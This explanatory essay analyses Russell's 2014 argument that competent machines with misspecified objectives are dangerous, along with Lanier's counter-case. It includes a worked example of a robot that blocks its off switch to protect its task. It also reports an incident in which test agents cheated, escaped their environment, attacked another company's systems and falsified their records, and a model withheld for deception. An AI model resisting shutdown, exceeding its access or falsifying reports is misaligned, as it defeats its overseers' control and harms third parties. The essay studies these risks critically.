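# Stuart Russell's 2014 essay "Of Myths and Moonshine" and its reply to Jaron Lanier

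## What did Lanier argue, and how did Russell come to reply?

In *Of Myths and Moonshine* (2014), Stuart Russell argued that the danger of artificial intelligence (AI) lies in machines that make very good decisions to pursue objectives people have stated imperfectly, and that such a machine could do great harm without being conscious. The short essay appeared that November on Edge, a website where scientists and writers discuss one another's ideas, as one of eighteen comments on a talk by Jaron Lanier.

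Russell is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. He and Peter Norvig wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. In *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*, Carroll calls it the classic text. Lanier is a computer scientist and musician. According to the website UnHerd, he developed the first virtual-reality headsets and gloves in the 1980s and has worked at Microsoft since 2006.

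### The invitation from Edge

Edge's editor, John Brockman, describes Lanier's visit in his introduction to Lanier's *The Myth Of AI* (2014). Lanier stopped by during a weekend in San Francisco. He had been thinking about news reports in which the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking warned of the dangers of AI, and he talked for an hour without interruption. As Lanier was leaving, the New York Times reporter John Markoff arrived and told Brockman to look out for his article, which ran on the front page on 12 November under the headline "Fearing Bombs That Can Pick Whom to Kill".

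Brockman reminded his readers that the worry was old. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had raised it in Wired in 2000, and the astronomer Martin Rees had raised it in a 2003 book. It had been revived in part by *Superintelligence*, a new book in which the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what happens when machines surpass people in general intelligence. Brockman invited comments of up to 500 words for Edge's Reality Club, on Lanier's piece or the wider subject. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, thought that Musk and Hawking had taken much from Bostrom. In *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014), MIRI also guessed that some of the commenters had not yet had time to read him.

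A superintelligence is a machine far more capable than people at almost all intellectual tasks. What it would do depends on its objective, which is what its developers built or trained it to achieve, as they actually stated or measured it. Researchers often write an objective as a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, higher for better. Because the outcome of an action is seldom certain, the machine compares actions by expected utility, the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

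Suppose a delivery robot can take a short road or a long one. The short road offers a 90 per cent chance of an early delivery, worth 10, and a 10 per cent chance of a wrecked parcel, worth −50, so its expected utility is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. The long road gets the parcel there late but safe, which is worth 6, so the robot takes it. The flower beds beside the road don't affect the robot's choice unless somebody has included them in the utilities.

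### Lanier's case

Lanier objected to the story that computer programs are a kind of life, or even a kind of person, and that history is leading inevitably to machines that will be smarter than us and take over. Some people welcome that prospect and others, including Musk and Hawking, dread it, but Lanier thought both camps had accepted the same story. He had no objection to the algorithms themselves. He had been chief scientist of the company that Google bought to get into face recognition, he loved that kind of work, and he thought it would be ridiculous to tell anyone not to study deep learning.

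Lanier argued, paradoxically, that AI would probably threaten us less if it were real than it does as a fake. By "fake" he meant that the term covers both a set of useful techniques and a mythology about a new creature, and that ordinary vocabulary gives people no good way to distinguish the two.

Lanier's argument does not require humanlike machines to be impossible. The blog Utopia or Dystopia, in a sympathetic account of his case on 30 November 2014, observed that none of that autumn's AI sceptics claimed they were. It also reported, from a Vanity Fair article, that Lanier himself thought such machines likely by around 2100. His complaint is about how the story affects engineering, science and the economy in the meantime.

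Lanier argued that some of the damage falls on the field itself. Companies and researchers promise a car that drives itself entirely, or a program that can hold a full conversation, when they can deliver only a partial version. People are disappointed, funding shrinks, and startups and careers fail. People in the field call these slumps AI winters, and Lanier admitted that his criticism of them was common. He saw a related harm in brain science, where confidence borrowed from computing encourages researchers to pretend they understand more than they do. He answered the claim that knowledge is growing exponentially by saying that an accelerating traveller still cannot say when he will arrive if he does not know how far he has to go.

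Lanier's argument about recommendation systems is more original. A shop or streaming service records what many people choose, finds correlations, and uses them to recommend things to others. The records measure taste only if they reflect what people would have picked anyway, but most customers have spent years picking from what the system showed them. The company then learns which of its suggestions worked rather than what its customers like. Lanier said that a legitimate system would need an observatory, a way to watch people whom its recommendations had never influenced. He also said that nobody could tell how far Amazon, Google's advertising business, Facebook or the dating apps were measuring people and how far they were manipulating them.

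Lanier overstated this a little. A company can withhold recommendations from a random group of users and compare, although other sites will already have steered those users. But his account of why people accept the advice is plausible. People learn from childhood to get along with others, so they tend to go along with a program that tells them what they like, and they have nothing to compare its advice with. He feared this would lead to a "rise of nonsense", a mass incompetence quite unlike the murderous computer of the *Terminator* films.

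Lanier thought the matter became serious when money was involved, and he used translation as his example. For three decades researchers tried to write a compact program that could take two dictionaries and translate between the languages. In the 1990s researchers at IBM and elsewhere got usable results by gathering an enormous number of human translations and matching phrases in a new document to phrases in the old ones. Slang and current events change daily, so companies must keep collecting fresh examples from millions of translators, who do not know about it and get nothing for it. Meanwhile the translators' pay and prospects decline.

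Lanier rejected the usual argument that translators' jobs, like those in the buggy-whip industry, should not be saved. He replied that customers stopped needing buggy whips, whereas the translation service still depends on the translators' work. He also disagreed that free online services repay the translators. He argued that a civilisation needs formal benefits, such as employment, savings and property, because informal ones stop when a person cannot turn up. For example, musicians who live from gig to gig earn nothing on a day when they miss work to care for a sick child.

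Lanier gave no figures for the fall in translators' earnings, and it is not obvious that dropping the word "AI" would raise their pay. Companies have enough reason to take free data even without a myth to excuse it. In Lanier's account, the myth hides the people who supplied the data, because customers see a freestanding mind when a company gives its service a name and a persona, like Siri or Cortana.

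Lanier compared belief in superintelligence to religion, with its arrival as the end of days and the machine that would then run the world as a god to be held in terrified awe. He cared most about who profits. He argued that priesthoods have told people to build pyramids for a deity when the labour served an elite, and that the owners of the biggest computers can likewise say that everyone who supplies data is helping "the AI". He added that he liked the people who had done well out of this economy and was probably one of them. The comparison has force as a criticism of how the industry distributes its rewards, but it does not show whether a dangerous machine is possible, since a belief may enrich those who spread it and still be true.

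### The killer drones

Lanier took up that question directly with a thought experiment. He imagines that somebody finds a way to 3-D print a small, cheap drone that can fly off and kill a person. In one version, disaffected teenagers or terrorists print so many that nobody can track them all down. In the other, an AI, "some kind of big data scheme", takes over the printers and sends out the same drones to kill people. He asks whether it makes any difference which of these happens.

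Lanier argued that the problem with lethal drones comes from the actuator, the part of a system that acts on the physical world. The victims would die even if an utterly random process were dispatching the drones. In his view, the AI would be "only ambiguously there and of little importance".

Lanier concluded that society must find a way to stop people from doing harm with such drones, which would take new rules and institutions. He believed that nobody in the technology world wanted to face this, and that talk of autonomous algorithms let them avoid it. Even if someone could prevent AI from ever happening, he argued, the drones would remain. He added that no algorithm in 2014 was good enough to run the second scenario.

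Lanier's argument is hard to fault as a case for controlling weapons. It is a weaker case for ignoring who or what controls them, because he assumes from the start that the AI does exactly what the teenagers do. Russell never mentioned the drones, but his essay concerns a machine that would choose its actions far better than the teenagers could.

### Lanier since 2023

Lanier has kept the core of this view since the arrival of large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, which learn from large amounts of text. Lanier (2023), in *Oy, AI*, called AI a mystification with a new kind of social collaboration behind it. A few months later, in The New Yorker's *There Is No A.I.*, he likened OpenAI's GPT-4 to a much larger Wikipedia, mashed together with statistics, and recommended thinking of AI "as a tool, not a creature". He found the idea of AI surpassing human ability silly, because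 he sees AI as made of human abilities. In a Guardian interview that Nielsen (2023) quotes in *Jaron Lanier Interview With The Guardian*, he said that a car goes faster than a runner, yet nobody calls the car a better runner. That may settle how to use the word "better", but people still have reason to care how capable AI becomes.

Lanier has since developed his complaint about the translators into a proposal he calls data dignity. When a model produces something valuable, its operator would trace the people whose work contributed most, credit them and perhaps pay them. If someone asks for an animated film of their children in an oil-painted world of talking cats, the credits might go to particular painters, cat portraitists, voice actors and writers. Supporters of the idea disagree about how detailed the accounting should be, and Lanier concedes that it still needs technical research. He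 also expects data dignity to help with safety, because if a chatbot turns deceptive or cruel, engineers could find the soap opera or fan fiction it drew on and adjust the inputs.

Lanier's view on extinction has changed. In 2014 he called the talk of an existential threat a "silly way of expressing anxiety" about technology. In the New Yorker essay he wrote that people could design and operate AI badly enough to cause their own extinction, and that it was "not unreasonable" to fear this. "I'm not anti-doomist," he told UnHerd in May 2023. He still thinks the danger comes from human folly, with people believing too much in the software's intelligence and confusing themselves to death with it. He would not sign that year's open letter asking for a pause in AI development because he thought it treated the technology as an alien entity, which nobody would know how to regulate.

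Lanier's favourite comparison from this period is the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner whose flight-correction software overrode its pilots and caused two fatal crashes. He blames the way Boeing sold and documented the software and trained the pilots, and he thinks the software itself was probably useful. The example fits his general view well but is harder to reconcile with his drone example, because the aircraft's actuators were ordinary. The crashes happened because a program moved them when it should not have, and the pilots did not understand what it was doing. Another of his 2023 scenarios, in which an enemy government sends everyone fake videos of their relatives under torture, also requires no new actuator.

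Lanier also still has little enthusiasm for the kind of research Russell asked for. He grants that work on alignment, which tries to make what an AI "wants" agree with what people want, has done much good. But he finds the protections vague and thinks they tempt people to get around them, so that the effort becomes "like trying to outwit a sneaky genie". He also doubts that a large model contains any definite representation of what it "wants".

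Lanier has recently made similar arguments. Brown University's *In visit to Brown, Jaron Lanier says people are thinking about AI all wrong* (2026) reports that he said in an April 2026 lecture that he was "kind of down with" the tool at the core, but that the culture, economics and politics around it needed to change. He added that the people behind a language model's output should be acknowledged, just as scientists cite one another. That November, the Taiwanese news service 商傳媒 reported in *傑倫·拉尼爾警告：矽谷AI恐陷成癮危機 重蹈社群媒體舊路* (2026) his warning that AI companies were repeating the mistakes of social media and might again build addictive products. Lanier works for Microsoft, and in *There Is No AI Really (It's Just People)*, a transcript that Pangambam (2026) published, he explains that the company lets him criticise it as long as he makes clear that he is not speaking for it.

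### When Russell's comment appeared

Russell's comment appeared after Lanier's talk, which is dated 14 November 2014. Some bibliographies give the same date for the comment, but it is the date of the whole Edge page, to which Brockman added comments as they came in. In a post of 18 November, MIRI replied to three other contributors and mentioned Russell only in an undated update at the end, where it announced that he "has now added" a reply. The comment may have gone up that day or somewhat later, but readers elsewhere online were discussing it in the week of 24 November.

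The wording of the comment also shows that Russell had read other contributors' comments. He borrows a phrase from Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer, disputes a time scale he attributes to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, and complains that many contributors were answering weak arguments and ignoring the substantial ones. He does not name Lanier.

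## Why does Russell locate the danger in good decisions and not in consciousness?

Russell counted the idea that machines will spontaneously become conscious and evil among the unconvincing arguments about AI. He put forward an argument about competence instead. The research group AI Impacts, in *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk*, picked out one passage as the core of it. Together with the sentences around it, the argument runs as follows:

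1. The main concern is a machine's ability to make high-quality decisions, where quality means the expected utility of the actions it chooses.
2. The machine's designer presumably supplies the utility function.
3. That function may not match what people value, which Russell thought "very difficult to pin down" even at best.
4. Whatever its task, a sufficiently capable system will prefer to stay in existence and to acquire physical and computational resources, because both help it to succeed.
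5. A highly capable decision-maker can therefore have an irreversible effect on humanity, especially if the Internet gives it access to people and infrastructure.

None of these steps involves consciousness. A delivery robot that compares two roads by expected utility will take the same road whether or not it feels anything. Russell said that machines could be dangerous without being conscious, but did not say whether they could be conscious. He assumed that a machine could make very good decisions without consciousness. Someone who thinks that only conscious beings can plan competently would reject that assumption, but even then the harm would come from the planning.

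Russell (2017) put it more bluntly in a later talk, *Defining Intelligence*, complaining that films and newspapers always show machines that become conscious and hate us. He said the real risk is extremely competent machines with objectives whose solution we turn out not to like.

Step 1 describes an ideal that no machine can reach, and Russell has spent much of his career working on that limit. In the same talk he pointed out that we can't maximise utility even on a chessboard, a tiny and fully visible piece of the world. He therefore defined intelligence by the best program that a given finite machine can run. This limit doesn't weaken the argument much, since a machine needs only to decide better than the people trying to stop it.

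### Why a machine would guard its off switch

Step 4 predates Russell's essay, and he credited the substantial arguments to "Omohundro, Bostrom, and others". Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, had argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that capable systems would tend to protect themselves, preserve their utility functions, improve themselves and acquire resources. By a "drive" he meant a tendency that will be present unless someone specifically counteracts it, so the word doesn't imply hunger or fear. Bostrom developed the idea in *Superintelligence*, where he called such instrumental goals convergent because they are useful for almost any final goal.

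Russell mentioned only self-preservation and resources. MIRI, following Bostrom, also stressed that an agent has reason to stop people from changing its goals, because it is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later. MIRI allowed an exception for an agent that strongly trusts the person making the change.

The delivery robot can illustrate how self-preservation follows from maximizing expected utility. Taking the safe road has a utility of 6. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the robot's owner will switch it off on the way, making the delivery worth nothing. The expected utility of setting out falls to 0.8 × 6 = 4.8. If blocking the switch lowers utility by only 0.5, the robot gets 5.5 by blocking it, so it does. If the chance of a shutdown were below about 8 per cent, blocking would lower expected utility, and the robot would leave the switch alone. So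 "any sufficiently capable intelligent system" is a little too strong, because the preference depends on how much interference lowers utility and on what else the utilities include.

Designers could make the robot stop at fixed points and ask for instructions. But if its objective gives no weight to those stops, they are just another obstacle to the delivery, and a clever enough robot would look for a way to avoid them or to get the answer it needs.

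A similar argument applies to acquiring resources. Russell credits Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, with the example of a machine that has to calculate as many digits of pi as possible and converts the whole planet into a calculator. In another version, the machine has to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. An AI-assisted proof arrived in November 2026 without the planet being converted, which shows that a hard goal doesn't by itself lead a machine to seize resources. This doesn't refute Minsky, because he imagined a machine with much more freedom and no other goals.

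*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a failure that Russell's essay did not consider. He said that machines would seek resources "not for their own sake". In the paper's example, the objective mistakenly gives a small reward for reaching an instrumental goal, which is useful only as a route to the real one. Achieving the real goal brings a large reward once, but the system must then spend a long time in an ordinary state. The policy with the best average reward is to stay at the instrumental goal forever, so a slight error by the designer can lead a system to treat a means as an end.

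The general argument still has prominent supporters, including Geoffrey Hinton. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reports his warning that AI systems may derive subgoals that make them want to get rid of people, even without a bad actor. This repeats Russell's step 4, and Hinton's authority adds no evidence for it.

### The variables nobody counted

Russell's most precise claim is that when a system optimises a function of n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of the variables the objective leaves out, they may strongly dislike the result.

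In an invented example with n = 2 and k = 1, a machine divides 100 units between x and y. Its objective depends only on x, but people value both, and a division is worth √(xy) to them.

| Division (x / y) | Machine's score | Worth to people |
|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 60 / 40 | 60 | about 49 |
| 90 / 10 | 90 | 30 |
| 100 / 0 | 100 | 0 |

When a weak optimiser raises its objective from 50 to 60, people lose almost nothing. They lose 20 with a better optimiser and everything with a perfect one. The objective is equally wrong in every row, so the extra harm comes entirely from the machine's skill.

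The starting point matters too. If the machine had begun at 10/90, which is also worth 30, its first forty units of progress would have raised the worth to 50. A designer who stopped watching there would conclude that the objective was good.

Russell's "often" needs a condition, which is that x and y compete. The machine reduces y to nothing because each unit of y could have been a unit of x. If the two don't compete, changing y does nothing for x. A chess program, for example, doesn't win more games by changing the temperature of the room. Sometimes y even helps x. If accidents stop a factory's production line, a machine that maximises output will maintain safety up to the point where more safety would no longer increase output.

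Step 4 extends the problem beyond a few unlucky cases. A machine that can use more land, energy and computing power for its task creates a trade-off between that task and whatever people were using those resources for.

Russell called this the old story of the genie, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold. In his 2017 talk, Russell credited the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who in 1960 had used the sorcerer's apprentice to warn that we must be sure the purpose we put into a machine is the one we really want. Wiener had seen Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which learned by playing against itself and came to play better than Samuel. The program disproved the comforting idea that a machine can never do more than its programmer knows how to do.

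Russell came to this argument late. He recalled that in 1994 he could see that controlling machines smarter than people would be a problem, but did not understand exactly why control would fail. According to a *Germansplaining* column in The New World about a more recent talk he gave in Munich, he now says that his 1994 textbook missed the King Midas problem.

### A formal version

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turned the claim about uncounted variables into theorems. They worked at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell co-founded. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Each attribute has a minimum, and resources are limited, so at some point more of one attribute means less of another. The person gives a robot a fixed objective that covers only J of the L attributes (Russell's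 k and n), and the robot gradually changes the world until that objective is as high as possible.

In their first theorem, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its objective ends at its minimum. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could improve its score by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise one in its objective, so it would not have settled. They call this result unsurprising and point out that the final state need not be bad. The √(xy) illustration follows the same pattern, with y ending at 0.

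The second theorem is much stronger. Name any level of utility, however low, and the robot will eventually push the person down to it or below, whichever attributes the objective covers. Two conditions must hold:

- For every level of utility, the possible states at least that good form a compact set, which here means a closed and bounded one. Loosely, if the robot changes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or undesirable.
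- At least one missing attribute has a low enough minimum. In the illustration y cannot fall below 0, so the loss stops there.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that the guarantee fails without the first condition. That condition holds, for example, in a simple class of cases where each attribute matters less, relative to the resources it takes, as the person gets more of it.

Their worked example is a recommendation system, the kind of program that Lanier accused of manipulating its users. The designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of these four attributes, and their squares cannot add up to more than 100. Because well-being is extremely hard to measure, the designers tell the system to maximise only revenue and engagement quality. Total utility rises at first, levels off and then falls, and the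 same happens with any other pair. The highest possible total is 20, with 5 of each attribute. A system that maximises two of them ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of about 14.1.

These results depend on a robot that never stops optimising and a person who never revises the objective, but real companies revise their objectives all the time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also studied a person who can give the robot a new objective, or switch it off, at regular intervals. If the robot may waste resources, the person's only safe choice is to switch it off at once, because it might destroy a great deal of something the objective leaves out for a tiny gain. If the robot never wastes resources, the person can make steady progress by always naming the attributes that matter most at that moment.

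That works only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for the person to react and does not interfere with the revisions. A robot that guards its off switch would interfere, so steps 3 and 4 of Russell's argument are worse together than either is alone. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists the paper among works on limiting a system's optimising power, which is another way to keep the robot from reaching the bottom row of the table.

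### Does this answer Lanier?

Lanier used the example of killer drones to argue that the actuator is the real problem, whoever or whatever sends the drones out. Russell comes closest to replying when he says that a highly capable decision-maker is especially dangerous when connected to "billions of screens and most of our infrastructure". In other words, plenty of actuators already exist, so nobody needs to invent a new one.

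MIRI replied in a footnote that calling the AI component unimportant beside the actuators is like saying that humans rule the planet because of our actuators and not because of our superior intelligence. The comparison is a bit too simple, since a clever animal without hands would not have built much either. But it points to a gap in the drone case, where Lanier fixes the weapon in advance and changes only who sends it. Unlike a random process, a good decision-maker would also choose which weapon to use, acquire others when the police seized the printers, and drop the whole plan if something else worked better.

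In Munich, Russell developed the point about screens. Dictators "achieved power through speech", he said, not with laser eyes that could fry whole armies, and AI can already speak to billions of people. If he is right, Lanier's advice to control the actuators becomes very hard to follow, because the actuators would include anyone the machine could persuade.

Lanier is still partly right, because a machine that can't affect anything can't harm anyone, however well it decides. Russell seems to agree. In the same talk, he said that an AI that spams people with sales pitches is no great loss, whereas one that controls nuclear codes or lethal weapons means "we're toast". Governments can also act now to restrict what AI systems can reach, without first working out what the systems are trying to achieve, but these restrictions become less effective as the systems get better at finding ways around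 them.

### Who writes the objective now?

Russell assumed in 2014 that a designer would specify the utility function, though he did say "presumably". This no longer describes the leading systems well. Developers train a model on enormous amounts of text, then use reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good results, to teach it skills such as mathematics and coding. They choose the rewards but do not specify what the finished model will pursue.

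Russell has acknowledged the change. In *Germansplaining* he says that developers "grow" these systems rather than design them, that the training amounts to "good dog" or "bad dog", and that the companies have no idea how the systems work.

His other recent statements are closer to the older view. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) called the design of systems around a fixed, known objective the "standard model" of AI, and predicted that it would become untenable because people cannot specify objectives completely and correctly. He repeated this in an October 2026 interview with The Information, which InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026) summarises in Ukrainian. He said the model worked in laboratories because a robot that can only drive around the building and greet visitors has few ways to surprise anyone.

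By that account, Russell also regrets introducing the term "value alignment" in 2014. People took it to mean that machines must match us perfectly and know exactly what we want, which he considers unattainable. This is a retreat from the essay's call for intelligence "provably aligned with human values".

Step 3 still holds when objectives are learned, and the problem it describes is probably worse. A developer can still reward the wrong thing, but the model can also learn an objective other than the one the developer rewarded, and nobody can read the learned objective directly from the model.

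Steps 1 and 4 are less certain. A model trained on human text may not maximise any single function, in which case it may have no stable goal to protect.

The Midas story also describes language models less well. Russell's current example is a machine told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, which gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials at once. A language model can infer from its training text that nobody wants this. The danger is that it may still do something other than what we meant, because inferring what people want is different from pursuing it.

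### What recent models have done

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) collects cases in which learning systems surprised their designers, many of which arose because the objectives captured the designers' intentions imperfectly. One hypothetical example is a household robot that has to minimise visible clutter and does so by hiding things in the wrong cupboards. Anecdotes can show that such failures happen, but not how often.

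In August 2026 researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, a safety group, investigated an incident during an OpenAI test of hacking skills. Some of the tasks accidentally had no legitimate solution. More than 1,200 agents set up an unauthorised channel to coordinate their cheating. Hundreds left the test environment and attacked another company's systems. They falsified the records of what they had done because they expected an automated evaluator to check them.

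Ajeya Cotra, who worked on the investigation, said that the agents did many things, such as getting themselves better Internet access, because these might be generally useful, and not because the agents had a specific plan for cheating. That is close to Russell's step 4. Some agents also willingly gave up their own environments to pass information to others. This also fits step 4, because Russell's machine would preserve itself only for the sake of its task, and would give up its existence when that served the task better. The incident does not show that the agents would have behaved this way on tasks they could solve honestly, and we can learn little from it about how a single agent behaves in ordinary use.

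Testing can also catch a bad model before it reaches the public. According to The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, OpenAI scrapped the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed it was deceptive and otherwise misaligned. "I think it's about time," Russell said.

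## What do the comparisons with nuclear fission and fusion establish?

Russell began and ended his essay with nuclear physics. He used the discovery of the chain reaction to argue that experts can be badly wrong about what is impossible, and fusion research to explain how his field should treat safety. The "myths" in his title are Lanier's, and "moonshine" was the physicist Ernest Rutherford's word for atomic power.

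The essay opens with the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard recalling 3 March 1939, when he and Walter Zinn fired neutrons at uranium at Columbia University. They watched a screen for flashes, which would mean that the uranium was releasing neutrons of its own. They saw the flashes, and Szilard had little doubt that "the world was headed for grief". Russell then goes back to September 1933.

### Rutherford's dismissal and Szilard's idea

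On 11 September 1933 Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day while crossing a London street, according to the historian Richard Rhodes, whose account Russell follows.

Jardine explains in *A Point of View* that if one neutron makes an atom release two, and each of those hits another atom, two neutrons become four, then eight, and so on. About eighty doublings would reach every atom in a kilogram of uranium.

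Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011) points out that Rutherford was discussing experiments that fired protons at atoms with a new accelerator. A nucleus repels protons, so most of them miss, and the accelerator uses far more energy than the few hits release. Rutherford was right about that method, but he wrongly extended his conclusion to every method, including those that used neutrons, which have no charge and so are not repelled. A sceptic about AI can make the same mistake by showing that today's techniques won't work and concluding that no technique will.

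Backreaction also reports a different explanation from the historian John Jenkin, who argues that Rutherford knew neutrons might release the energy and deliberately played this down because he dreaded a new weapon. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* likewise describes Rutherford's fear that people would release the atom's energy before they had learned to live in peace. If Jenkin is right, the remark was not an honest forecast, so it is weak evidence of how well experts predict. It would instead be a reason to distrust experts' public reassurances.

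Russell's claim that the gap was a matter of hours is uncertain too. Jardine notes that Szilard told the story in two ways. In one, he had the idea as soon as he read the newspaper report. In the other, he worried about the problem for weeks and solved it in early October. Jardine finds the later date more plausible, partly because Szilard had a heavy cold at the time of the lecture, but admits that this is a guess.

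When Szilard had the idea of a chain reaction, he did not know which element would sustain one. He wanted to test all 92 known elements, at an estimated cost of $8,000, but could not find the money. His experiments with beryllium and indium failed. He did not know to try uranium until Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered its fission in December 1938. The Columbia experiment came five and a half years after his idea, the first reactor after nine years, and the bomb after almost twelve.

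Russell's "hours" therefore cover only the time between Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power and Szilard's idea of a chain reaction. People who have to prepare for a technology care more about the time between the idea and a working device, and Szilard made some use of those years. He assigned his patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, and in August 1939 he and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about the bomb in a letter.

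### How far away was human-level AI?

Russell wrote only that the gap "may sometimes" be this short, and a single case can't support more than that. People remember Rutherford's remark because it turned out to be wrong. Few people remember who correctly dismissed perpetual motion machines, so we can't infer from the famous errors how often confident dismissals fail. The same problem affects Clarke's First Law, by which a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something impossible is very probably wrong. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) half-jokingly applied that law to Russell's later book.

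Russell aimed the story at Rodney Brooks. In *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (Robohub, 2014), Brooks argued that a malevolent AI would need intentions, a direct understanding of the world, dexterous hands and a deep understanding of people, and that this would take "most likely, centuries". He pointed out that his company's cleaning robot, the Roomba, could not tell a person from any other obstacle, and that aeroplanes had existed for a century before engineers got one to land on a branch as birds do.

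Brooks was forecasting difficulty rather than claiming impossibility, so he was not quite in Rutherford's position. But his confidence was odd, because in the same article he called the time scale "a completely open question" and cited a study of 95 predictions in which experts had done no better than anyone else. Kaj Sotala, who co-wrote that study, replied that if nobody knows, we shouldn't be too confident in either direction.

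MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), which quotes that reply, adds a comparison with flight. In 1850 a well-informed person had good reason to doubt that anyone would build a heavier-than-air flying machine within 60 years, but no good reason to say it was centuries away. This is a better argument than Russell's because it doesn't depend on a striking coincidence of dates. It also counts against people who are sure a technology is about to arrive.

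Russell was fairly optimistic about progress. In Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), he said he saw no clear major obstacle to human-level AI once two or three big problems were solved. One was how a machine could invent high-level actions. A person thinks "unlock the door" and then fetches the key, but a program that plans only in tiny movements never reaches that step.

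In March 2025, Nathan Myhrvold, from whom Russell borrowed the phrase "miracle of understanding", told an audience in Seattle that AI was three to five miracles away from human intelligence, GeekWire reported. He said AI could not yet create a new abstract concept, give it meaning and reason about it. The Letter Two's *Microsoft’s First CTO Says AI Is ‘Three to Five Miracles’ Away* (2025) records his explanation that developers had to make up for this by training AI on every example they could imagine. He would not give a date, saying it could happen tomorrow, might already have happened that night, or could take another ten years.

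The AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis came less than two years later. Mathematics consists largely of reasoning about abstract concepts, so AI can now do at least part of what Myhrvold found missing. The proof doesn't settle whether AI can create new concepts, because a proof may combine old ones in a new way. Still, Myhrvold's "tomorrow" now looks closer to the truth than his "ten years".

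Brooks expected that, with spectacular luck, AI would have the intentionality of a lizard within thirty years. That estimate now looks far too low for software, though it has held up better for robots. In November 2026, Robohub noted that the AI100 report still listed embodied AI, which acts through a physical body, among the field's open grand challenges.

### How small a risk deserves attention?

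Russell conceded that nuclear history proves nothing about AI or two other feared disasters, gray goo (tiny self-copying machines that consume everything) and strangelets (hypothetical particles that might convert ordinary matter into more of themselves). But he said there was no need for proof, "just a convincing argument pointing to a more-than-infinitesimal possibility".

Taken literally, a standard that requires only a more-than-infinitesimal chance of disaster justifies too many worries. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing eight billion people means eight expected deaths, while a 10 per cent chance means 800 million. Both chances meet the standard, but it would be absurd to spend the same effort on each.

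Another story about Szilard's idea makes the point better. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, recounts that the physicist Isidor Rabi asked Enrico Fermi what he thought of the chain reaction, and Fermi replied "Nuts!" When Rabi pressed him, Fermi said he meant that it was a remote possibility, perhaps 10 per cent. Rabi answered that 10 per cent was not remote if we might die of it. The website, a companion to a book on the dangers of superintelligence, explicitly rejects the moral that every remote possibility is worth worrying about. Rabi's answer worked because Fermi had given a number, which Russell did not do.

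The word "convincing" therefore has to exclude most of the bad worries. For example, when people feared that a particle collider might make strangelets, physicists pointed out that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions on the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. We have no comparable reassurance about machines more capable than people, because nobody has ever lived alongside one.

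How strong the argument must be also depends on the action it supports. In 2014 Russell wanted more research, which is cheap, so a modest probability was enough. MIRI added that a distant date does not justify waiting if safety takes longer to develop than capability. If a general AI were 200 years away and a safe one 250, we would need to start working on safety now.

In a 2015 interview quoted by Sophos News (2015), Russell compared saying that superintelligence may never arrive with driving towards a cliff and hoping to "run out of gas soon". That is a fair reply to someone who already accepts that superintelligence would be dangerous. To persuade anyone else, Russell needs his argument about objectives.

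### Is alignment like containment?

Russell ended his essay by arguing that alignment should be an intrinsic part of AI, as containment is of fusion research. A fusion reactor releases energy by merging light nuclei, usually those of two heavy forms of hydrogen. The nuclei repel each other, so engineers have to heat the fuel to more than 100 million degrees Celsius to make them collide hard enough to merge. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, a gas whose electrons have separated from their nuclei. Contact with the reactor's walls would cool the plasma, so the most common design uses magnets to hold it in a ring away from them. This works because the plasma's charged particles spiral around magnetic field lines.

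Physicists measure how well a reactor confines its plasma by the confinement time, which is the energy stored in the plasma divided by the power it loses. A plasma that stores 300 megajoules and loses 100 megawatts has a confinement time of three seconds. If the time is too short, heat escapes faster than fusion can replace it, and the reactor produces no useful power. Fusion researchers therefore have to work on confinement themselves rather than leave it to a separate safety team.

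Russell thought commercial pressure would have the same effect on AI. In the Quanta interview he imagined a household robot that finds the fridge empty and the children hungry, and cooks the cat. One or two such incidents would stop people buying robots, so manufacturers would have a strong incentive to get their robots' values right. This supports his remark in the essay that even fairly unintelligent systems will need value alignment if they operate around people.

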